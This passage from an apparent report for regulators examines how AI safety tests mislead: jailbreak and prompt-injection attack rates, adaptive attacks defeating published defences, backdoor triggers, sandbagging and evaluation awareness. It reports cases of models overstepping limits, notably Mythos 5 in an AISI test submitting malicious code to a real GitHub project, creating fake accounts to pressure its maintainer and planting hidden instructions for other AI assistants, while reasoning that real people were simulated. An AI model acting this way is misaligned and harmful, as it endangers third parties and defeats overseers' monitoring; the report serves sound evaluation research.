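Suppose the provider replaces the plain requests with a fixed attack set. It takes 100 requests for attack code and sends each one in ten disguises, which again makes 1,000 probes. The numbers in this example are invented:

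| Attack | Requests it works on, out of 100 | Requests that this or any earlier attack works on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 13 |
| C | 9 | 21 |
| D | 5 | 25 |
| E | 7 | 31 |
| F | 8 | 38 |
| G | 6 | 43 |
| H | 9 | 51 |
| I | 5 | 55 |
| J | 7 | 61 |

The chatbot failed on 70 of the 1,000 probes, so the average attack success rate is 7 percent. No single attack succeeded on more than 9 percent of the requests. But an attacker who tries all ten attacks on each request can get attack code for 61 of the 100 requests. A regulator who receives only the ten success rates can't work out that number, because the same rates could produce anything from 9, if the attacks all worked on the same few requests, to 70, if no two attacks worked on the same request.

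Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, made this point about programs that recognise images. In his extreme case, each of a thousand attacks fools the program on a different one of a thousand images, so each attack has a success rate of 0.1 percent, but together they succeed on every image. He recommended choosing the best attack for each image before averaging the results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testers, gives the same advice.

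The calculation assumes that the attacker can experiment freely. Goodfellow notes that a company may ban an account that seems to be trying out attacks, although someone with a copy of the model can experiment on that instead. If all ten attacks had failed on all 100 requests, the average and the best-attack rate would both be zero, and any remaining risk would come from attacks that were not on the list.

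The share of attacks that succeed can be much lower than the share of harmful behaviours that attackers elicit at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make one of 13 models do something harmful and hide it from the user. Only 0.5 percent of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and participants elicited all 37 behaviours.

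The rate per attempt also depends on who takes part. A crowd of beginners would lower it without making any model safer. On the other hand, participants could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rates as measures of security in actual use.

### What happened to the image classifiers

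The same problem arose earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine argued that their defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the defences interfered with the signal that standard attack programs follow, so those programs failed even though the classifier was still easy to fool. Attacks better fitted to these seven defeated six completely and one partly.

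One of the two remaining defences trained the classifier on attack images, and the new tests did not contradict its designers' claims. But as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

Designers responded by testing more thoroughly. In 2017 almost none of them tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless used well-known tools to circumvent all 13 of the recent defences they had chosen to cover a range of ideas. Many of the designers had reused an attack fitted to a different defence without refitting it to their own. No single attack strategy would have worked against all 13. If a provider describes its tests as adaptive, the regulator should therefore ask what the testers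 adapted the attacks to.

### Gemini and 1,799 old attacks

Google DeepMind ran into the same problem while making its Gemini models more resistant to injected instructions. To measure progress, Shi, Lin and colleagues (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) wrote thousands of invented conversations in which a user mentions private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry in which an attacker has planted a message. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the private information to the attacker.

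Three automated methods produced the planted messages. Each method tested messages on one set of conversations, and the team then scored the best message on conversations the method had not used. The attacker had to find one message that worked on many users without knowing what they had said. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded on more than 70 percent of the conversations in every scenario, and a highly successful message cost less than $10 to produce.

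The company then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks and the right way to respond to them. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with messages developed against Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92 percent to 18 percent. The team then used its attack methods to develop new messages against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best message's success rate fell only from 100 percent on the older model to 94.6 percent on Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario, and from 99.8 to 53.6 percent in the email scenario. Shi and colleagues write that without these further tests they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

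Adaptation probably explains much of the gap between 18 and 94.6 percent, but these two numbers aren't enough to determine how much, because the gap has other causes too. The 18 percent is an average over many messages, while the 94.6 percent is the result for the single best one. The fixed set also covered different tools and more kinds of private information.

The three adaptive methods gave very different results. In the calendar scenario, one had a success rate of 94.6 percent, another had a rate of 59.6 percent, and the third never succeeded. A tester who had used only the third method could have reported a perfect score against an adaptive attack.

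Adapting did not always help, either. The team also tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 with each of the three methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as those developed against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, possibly because the defence gave the attack program confusing feedback without stopping a good attack. A careful test therefore includes both kinds of attack.

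Training the model and also adding a warning not to reveal private information held up much better, reducing the strongest method's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2 percent. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share their private information, for example to book a flight.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection the way security experts test software. For most of these, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, drawing on three families of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to catch scoring errors.

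Adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. Two methods that add instructions to the prompt had let through as little as 1 percent of fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks got past both more than 95 percent of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, is the closest parallel to the provider's chatbot. It failed on every request the team tried from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

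On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants found a successful attack every time. The human figure combines the best results from hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the one program tested. Still, automated attacks alone can miss weaknesses that a large, determined group would find.

The study provides less evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. For some filters, their program could also see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt, which an ordinary customer can't. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop most of the people who would attack it, and the researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated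 attackers.

### A guard that added one round

More recent models are harder to attack, but fixed tests still overstate how much a guard adds. In September 2026, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agent, with HarmBench supplying the harmful requests for both. Two attack programs could query the guarded agent and revise their prompts, up to a fixed number of queries. The agent ran on the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are the attack success rates in percent:

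| Guard | Plain requests | Attacks written in advance | Adaptive: AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive: X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 25.6 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 97.9 | 39.9 |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0 | 9.6 | 93.4 | 35.2 |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 0.9 | 3.1 | 17.8 | 7.8 |

Llama Guard 3, a filter that screens what users send, cut the success rate of plain requests to about a ninth, but it made almost no difference against the attack program AutoDAN-Turbo. In a separate run with 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo typically needed three rounds to break the unguarded agent and four to break the one with Llama Guard.

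On average, the jailbreaks written in advance did no better against the unguarded agent than plain requests. A provider that ran this set could still say it had tested its model against jailbreaks.

Le and colleagues left two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of the fixed comparison because they hardly ever failed the fixed tests, even without a guard. But the adaptive programs often succeeded against the same unguarded models. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.3 percent of the time on GLM-5.2, and X-Teaming 28.1 percent of the time on Kimi K3.

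The researchers' own defence, in the last row of the table, turns each successful attack into a rule that the agent consults later. It did far better than the others. However, both attack programs are general-purpose, and the study doesn't include an attack built to exploit this defence's memory. Given what happened to the 13 image defences in 2020, the 7.8 percent result needs to be tested by someone trying to disprove it.

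### Defences that held

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve its attempts and learned only whether they had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, let through none of the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71 percent against the same filter with more computing power and more feedback. The two studies used different set-ups, but one would expect success rates to rise in this order as attackers become stronger. Some other defences do much better because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

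Progent instead restricts which actions the agent may take for a given task, and the adaptive attacks got past it only 7.7 percent of the time. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a hand-made adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for the standard attack. A single failed attack is weak evidence, and the paper calls its contrast with other kinds of defence suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, the two studies together count against the idea that every defence fails once attackers adapt.

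The protection can make the agent less useful. In the second study, the share of workplace tasks that the agent completed fell from 56.3 to 28.5 percent. Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most 7 percentage points for Progent, so the loss seems to vary a lot with the set-up. *MetaPI* (2026), a set of adaptive tests from November, found no existing defence that combined strong security with strong performance on the user's own tasks.

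Restricting actions also won't help the provider much with attack code. An agent that pays bills has no reason to email the user's files to a stranger, so a rule can forbid it. But a chatbot is supposed to write a lot of harmless code, and no simple rule about permitted actions separates that code from attack code.

### What fixed sets are still good for

A defender of fixed attack sets could agree with all of this and still value them for comparing models. If two models face identical inputs, a difference in their scores comes from the models and not from the attackers' mood or skill. A fixed set is also cheap enough to run every week. Adaptive testing is so expensive that *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used only 40 cases, picked because they were vulnerable. Some defences that had looked strong on fixed tests failed up to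 50 percent of the time in this adaptive test. The failure rate would probably be lower on a full set.

The competition data largely support this defence. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them again on all 13. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, failing 2.5 percent of the time, and the overall order was much the same as in the live competition. The notable exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model by a wide margin but failed less often than two others on the frozen set, at 45 percent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users choose a model. Anthropic uses one this way when it reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

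Comparing an old model with its successor is riskier. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part in the competition, failed on only 16 percent of the frozen attacks. It may well be safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the low rate may partly reflect that people had made about 19,600 attempts to find weaknesses in the older model and none on the newer one. DeepMind's 1,799 prompts had already made a new model look better than it was for the same reason.

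Fixed sets are most reliable for catching regressions. If an attack that failed last month works today, something has got worse, and the tester can conclude this without making assumptions about how attackers behave. Secrecy helps, as it does with other probes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) withholds its exact prompts and recommends giving developers a general description of each failure instead.

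A low score on a fixed set also needs a baseline. Even with no defence, the fixed attack in Ma and colleagues' study succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time, so every defence they tested on it looked excellent. A provider that wants credit for a safeguard has to report the attack's success rate with the safeguard switched off.

### Reporting the attacker's effort

Testers have found ways past nearly every system they have seriously attacked, so the amount of work an attack took is more informative than whether it succeeded. AISI measures this work in hours of expert time. Its testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they found one in every system they tested, but the time needed for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six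 months apart.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same change as an increase from minutes to several hours. That is real progress and would deter many curious people, but it would hardly hinder a group that can spend a month on the problem.

Testers can also express effort in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much a cost-conscious attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a field. It calls safeguards weak if that costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. A regulator can compare these amounts with what a teenager or a criminal gang could spend, and many gangs could afford $5,000. The estimate depends on which attacks were available to the testers, so an attacker with a better one would spend less.

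Any figure for attackers' effort is easy to inflate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests filters against human attackers, offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 and asked participants to report their own hours. Its query count included only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, because others might have been using the free access for something else. Without this rule, thousands of harmless messages could be counted as attacks that the filter had withstood.

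The success rate also depends on the model used to write the attacks. In *MetaPI*'s tests, a GPT model acting as the attacker succeeded only 29 percent of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write attacks. A provider that used such an attacker and reported only the low success rate would credit its own model for the attacker's refusals.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording how many separate searches the attackers made, the limit on responses, the rule for stopping, and every prompt and response in order, including failed calls. It also recommends that testers send each plain request as many times as they try the attack on it, because some of the attack's successes may otherwise come from repetition alone.

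A useful entry in the provider's record might read, "Six testers, four of them experienced in attacking language models, worked for a total of 300 hours on the version that customers get. They knew which filters were on but didn't have the model's weights. They sent 40,000 messages in 220 separate searches, could revise their attack after every answer, and stopped when the time ran out. They obtained working attack code for two of 50 requests, the first after 190 hours."

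This entry lets the regulator judge whether likely attackers have more time, skill or access than the testers had. The 190 hours are only one team's result, and another team might need a day. The MLCommons benchmark's designers want the detailed evidence kept securely for authorised auditors, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's word.

Even a well-documented figure describes only the first person to succeed. If that person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, other users can copy it in a minute until the provider notices and blocks it.

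## Models that behave differently when tested

Whether the tester sends a thousand plain requests or attacks the model for 300 hours, the results show only how the model behaves under test. The provider's fifth premise, that the chatbot behaves the same way with customers, can be false for three reasons.

The test may contain too few inputs of some kind. A self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads may do badly for an owner who drives through snow every day, even though its software works exactly as it did in the tests.

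The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and act differently as a result. It might be more careful when a task looks like a safety test, or less careful because it treats its surroundings as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt.

Finally, the model may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. This usually depends on the model recognising a test, but it may also do it because somebody told it to. Sandbagging mainly weakens claims that a model can't do something, while evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, also weakens claims about how the model usually behaves and what it refuses to do. A tester can add inputs that the probe set is missing, but that doesn't help if the model recognises the new inputs as a test too.

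### A model with a hidden trigger

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how badly a test can mislead a *black-box* tester, who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The model in the proofs behaves exactly like a safe one unless the input contains a *trigger*. A trigger can be any feature of the input, such as snow on the road, abusive language or a sign that a real customer is writing. A share ε (epsilon) of the test inputs contains a trigger, and so does a larger share δ (delta) of the inputs in actual use. L is the extra harm the model does on inputs with a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

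If a tester draws m inputs at random from the test mix and none contains a trigger, the record looks the same as a safe model's. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the harm in use will, for at least one of the two models, be wrong on average by at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the chatbot always responds to its trigger with attack code, and the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs but one in ten customer requests. A tester who sends 1,000 random probes has a 90 percent chance of missing the trigger. The tester would then see no failures and the usual ceiling on the failure rate would be 0.3 percent, but the chatbot would produce attack code a million times a day. The formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points, or about 226,000 requests a day.

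The error has to be large because a tester who has seen no failures can't tell whether the failure rate in use is zero or 10 percent. A guess of 5 percent would be 5 points off in either case. The minimum error in the theorem is smaller than this, partly because the tester sometimes encounters the trigger and partly because the proof loses a factor of two.

Srivastava also calculates how many random probes a tester needs to hit at least one trigger. To keep the chance of missing them all below η (eta), the tester needs ln(1/η)/ε probes. If one in 10,000 test inputs contains a trigger (ε = 0.0001), 95 percent confidence requires ln(20)/0.0001, or about 30,000 probes. The ceiling for a clean record comes from the same arithmetic, but the tester doesn't know ε and so can't know whether 30,000 probes are enough. If the trigger never occurs in the test mix, no number of random probes from it will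 find the trigger.

### How far the proofs reach

The paper's abstract concludes that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such models when the test is likely to contain few triggers or none. The theorem guarantees an error of only (εL/4) × (1 − mε) for testers who choose each probe based on earlier answers, although the abstract's conclusion seems to cover them too. With the same numbers, that error is about 225 requests a day, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

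The guarantee is weak because the proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. No testing strategy can then find them faster than chance, but customers also encounter them just as rarely as the tester does. Someone who skipped the test and reported a failure rate of zero would be off by only one in 10,000 on average. Srivastava acknowledges in a remark that the bound depends on ε and not on δ, but a regulator who reads only the abstract could easily miss this.

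Srivastava has to assume that whoever runs the deployed model holds a secret key for producing triggers in order to prove a large error against a clever tester. Under that assumption, no tester with realistic computing power could do noticeably better than guessing. The result matters if somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor in the model, but ordinary customers have no such key. Srivastava also says the proofs concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models work this way.

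Only the result for random sampling remains, and its error is large only when inputs that are common in use are rare in the test. A provider can reduce this difference between test and use by drawing probes from real use. In the example, one customer request in ten contains the trigger, so 30 randomly chosen requests would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that contains it. This fails if the trigger is present only in live use, because a request copied into the test would lack it.

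Srivastava's last theorem covers testers who have a detector that reads the model's internal state and flags triggers. The detector's quality, γ (gamma), is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus one. To estimate the harm in use to within an error r with confidence 1 − η, the theorem's sample size is (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η) from real use, and as many from the test mix. If the detector is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of input, an estimate to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes about 1.5 million samples from each source.

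This result is weak support for inspecting a model's internals. By the inequality the theorem relies on, a tester who scored randomly chosen customer requests would need about 18,000 of them for the same accuracy. The advantage over black-box testing comes from having real inputs, which a black-box tester could also use.

The formulas that correct for the detector's mistakes also seem to contain an error. For the chatbot that fails on one customer request in ten, they would give an estimate of 1.2 percent however many samples the tester collected. An extension of the theorem for clever testers has a similar problem, because its formula gives zero in the case where, according to the paper, it matches the original. Neither mistake affects the result for random sampling.

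### Prompts that look like tests

Asking a model whether it recognises a test gives it a hint. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead examined the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it pairs of texts that differed only in whether the answer acknowledged a test, and built a detector from the average difference in activity. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, the detector rated the test prompt as more test-like 82 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a rule based only on length.

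The researchers then applied it to four sets of prompts that testers use to study deception. It classified 37 percent of one set as test-like, 81 percent of another, 94 percent of a third and all of the fourth. The lowest figure was for a set of short descriptions that resemble real situations.

These figures show that Llama represents something correlated with being tested, but not that it behaves differently as a result. The detector may be partly picking up style, since it tended to rate heavily formatted text and real users' mathematics questions as test-like.

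In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Random guessing among four options would have scored about 25 percent, so Llama must have identified many of the correct answers and avoided them. Adding a line to the prompt to make the model treat the situation as real deployment restored 83 percent of the lost accuracy. However, Llama was following an instruction to do badly. A model that underperforms for some other reason may not score below chance, and the same prompt line may not restore its accuracy, so regulators can't rely on either.

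An agent can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A realistic prompt is of limited use if the test environment reveals who is running the test. In the same month, AISI tested whether recent Anthropic models would undermine safety research and couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour.

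### A real target taken for a simulated one

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces them to AI agents in a routine hacking test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out the most they could do. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the agents took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, and nobody had told them to stay off the internet.

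The worst case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was given the task of retrieving protected information from a simulated computer network (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

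Other models also overstepped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake about which parts of the internet belonged to the exercise. AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident with altered information. When a model's context fills up during a long task, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns,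 with an offline program simulating the responses to its commands, or asked it a direct question about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But its attack rate stayed the same. With all 16 additions, it carried on in every one of 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as carrying on, so not every run ended with an attempt to deliver malicious code.)

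Only a direct order made much difference. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 carried on in 3 of 25 runs. It usually stopped when told to, but didn't infer that it should stop from the facts that made the order necessary.

### Reasons that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning", in which its conclusion depended on what would let it finish its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation in 90 percent of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated.

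This last finding is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real, and the researchers knew this when they decided which arguments were invalid. A bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. The comparison between models is better evidence. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

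Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic has reported four similar incidents from its own hacking tests, in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these cases, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's incident immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. These statements are about different incidents, so both may be true.

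AISI had switched off safeguards that customers get, so the rates in these replays don't show how often a public chatbot would attack someone. The test is closer to actual use for Anthropic's trusted partners, who also use Mythos 5 without some of those safeguards. Anthropic's own tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### Two zeros with different causes

AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each begins with a summary of failed attempts and names a target the model may attack. The researchers recorded how often the model instead tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read its reasoning to find out why it stopped when it did.

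| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | outside the task or harmful |
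| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might well go ahead where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of its task or the harm the attack would do. A regulator who saw only the scores would miss this difference and rate the two models as equally safe.

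Good behaviour in an alignment test may not carry over to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, so the researchers can't tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

Astra's 32 percent, by contrast, may be too high, because it might attack less often if it took the target to be real. In 89 percent of its runs, its reasoning correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated. AISI nevertheless advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its situation as a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5's output made the same claim about a real person. OpenAI has also found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use.

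OpenAI's own test had produced a very different result for Astra. The test, based on an earlier incident, checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. In AISI's exercises, Astra, the newer model, did worse, at 32 percent compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

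The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both results can be correct. But Astra's perfect score evidently didn't carry over to a fairly similar situation. Six days after publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI expanded the limitations section to say that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Awareness that stays out of the transcript

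Most of these figures on awareness come from the reasoning that models write before they act. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and uses another model to search for it. A critical essay, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra engaged in metagaming in at least half of the runs of one contrived test. The essay argues that a more capable model would probably recognise more tests but write less about recognising them.

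AISI's exercises give some support to the idea that a model's written reasoning understates what it can recognise, though the written reasoning alone cannot confirm this. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. Some of the difference may come from the question, which could lead the model to look for a purpose. The 2 percent figure is best read as a minimum, and the 45 percent figure as a sign of what the model can work out when prompted.

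### Questions about conduct

The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is a problem for any probe that asks a model what it would do or whether an action is wrong. A provider could describe the GitHub scenario, with all the facts about the maintainer, and ask in a single question whether an attack would harm a real person. Mythos 5 would usually answer correctly. The score would be accurate, but it would be evidence only that the model can judge the case, not that it will act on that judgement as an agent.

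Mythos 5 wasn't alone in this. In the replays, six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, all but Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models. A provider could therefore make its model look more or less consistent by rewording the question.

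The longer Mythos 5 had been working on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Most question-and-answer probes use a fresh conversation, so they would not detect this change.

One likely reason for the gap is that a question directs the model's attention to the harm, whereas nothing did so during the task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. AISI suspects that the models' alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but it doesn't have enough information about that training to check.

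The evidence is also limited because all of it comes from hacking exercises, and because Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, both ran the simulations and classified the results. The gap may be smaller in other fields, but a provider that sells an agent can't assume that it is. The thousand requests for attack code wouldn't show how large the gap is, since each ends after one answer.

For an agent, the evaluation record should include long tasks in which the first attempts fail, and the scorer should judge the model's actions, not its description of them. The provider should also report how often the model's reasoning mentioned a safety test or a simulation, and give separate failure rates for runs with and without such mentions. If the model fails much more often when it doesn't mention a safety test, the overall rate probably underestimates how often it would fail in real use. If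 most failures come from runs in which the model called the target simulated, the overall rate may be an overestimate, unless the model also mistakes real people for simulated ones.

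## Methods for widening what the probes cover

A provider that accepts these criticisms can add probes such as long agent tasks in which the first attempts fail, requests in other languages, and adaptive attacks. It may then report that its coverage has gone up. Coverage is a share of some total, so the regulator has to ask what the provider included in that total.

### Coverage of what?

Suppose the thousand requests include every kind of attack code on the provider's own list of 12. All are in English, although people write to the chatbot in 40 languages, and none uses a jailbreak. The provider can truthfully report that the requests cover 100 percent of the kinds of code on its list, 25 percent of the risks the Code always includes (one of the four), 2.5 percent of the languages, or zero percent of known jailbreak techniques. If a fifth of the relevant requests that users send resemble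 any of the probes, the coverage of real use is 20 percent.

Some testers instead measure coverage inside the model. Software researchers have counted how many of a neural network's units a set of tests activates. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that later work found that raising this number doesn't reliably expose more defects. *RACC* (2026) uses a narrower measure. It runs a sample of harmful prompts to find the internal activity linked to safety, then checks how much of that activity a set of jailbreaks triggers.

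High coverage is useful only if it leads testers to failures they would otherwise have missed. *M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a shortened set of tests by the failures it exposes and by those that remain among the inputs it passed. A provider could judge its old and new probe sets the same way if it has a larger collection to compare them with.

### Filling the rows of a legal list

The most direct way to widen a probe set for a regulator is to list the risks named in the law, assign each existing probe to one of them, and write new probes for any risk that has few or none. Prandi and colleagues assigned the probes in six public benchmarks to the risks listed in the Code and found that several risks had none.

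In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) chose benchmarks for the EuroSafeAI index, which rates models on the Code's four listed risks. Because "loss of control" is too broad for any single test, they took specific harms from a public database of AI risks, then matched each benchmark to the harms it tests and each harm to one of the four risks. They kept the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence and removed near-duplicates, which left 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks.

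The evidence is still uneven. Of the 12,039 responses that two AI judges both scored, 6,605 were about manipulation and only 550 were about loss of control. These figures exclude questions that a fixed rule could score. Emmerson and colleagues also acknowledge that experts could reasonably disagree with their mapping.

Writing probes for an empty row has become much quicker. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios that test for a behaviour the researcher chooses. Anthropic used it to build benchmarks for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage during long tasks, and ran them on 16 models. Designing and generating all four benchmarks took a few days.

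A tester can check such a benchmark by running it on two versions of a model, one of them trained to show the behaviour. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports on an agent that builds tests this way. Its tests distinguished the two versions in 88 percent of runs, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This is a good check for a regulator to request, because a benchmark that can't detect a planted behaviour is unlikely to detect a natural one.

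Even a list with every row filled covers only the risks its writers thought of. It can also look more complete than it is. Of the 21 people who tried the EuroSafeAI dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Ten features and six tests

A model may refuse a request in Spanish and refuse a request with an attached file, but comply when a request in Spanish comes with a file. To find such failures, the tester has to combine features. Ten yes-or-no features have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, which is a lot if every test is a long agent task. But if the tester only wants every *pair* of settings to occur somewhere, six tests are enough:

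| Test | Features present in the request for attack code |
|---|---|
| 1 | not in English, spelling mistakes, long earlier conversation, claimed profession, attached file, deadline |
| 2 | not in English, spelling mistakes, long earlier conversation, fictional story, tools available, custom system prompt |
| 3 | not in English, claimed profession, attached file, fictional story, tools available, repeated after a refusal |
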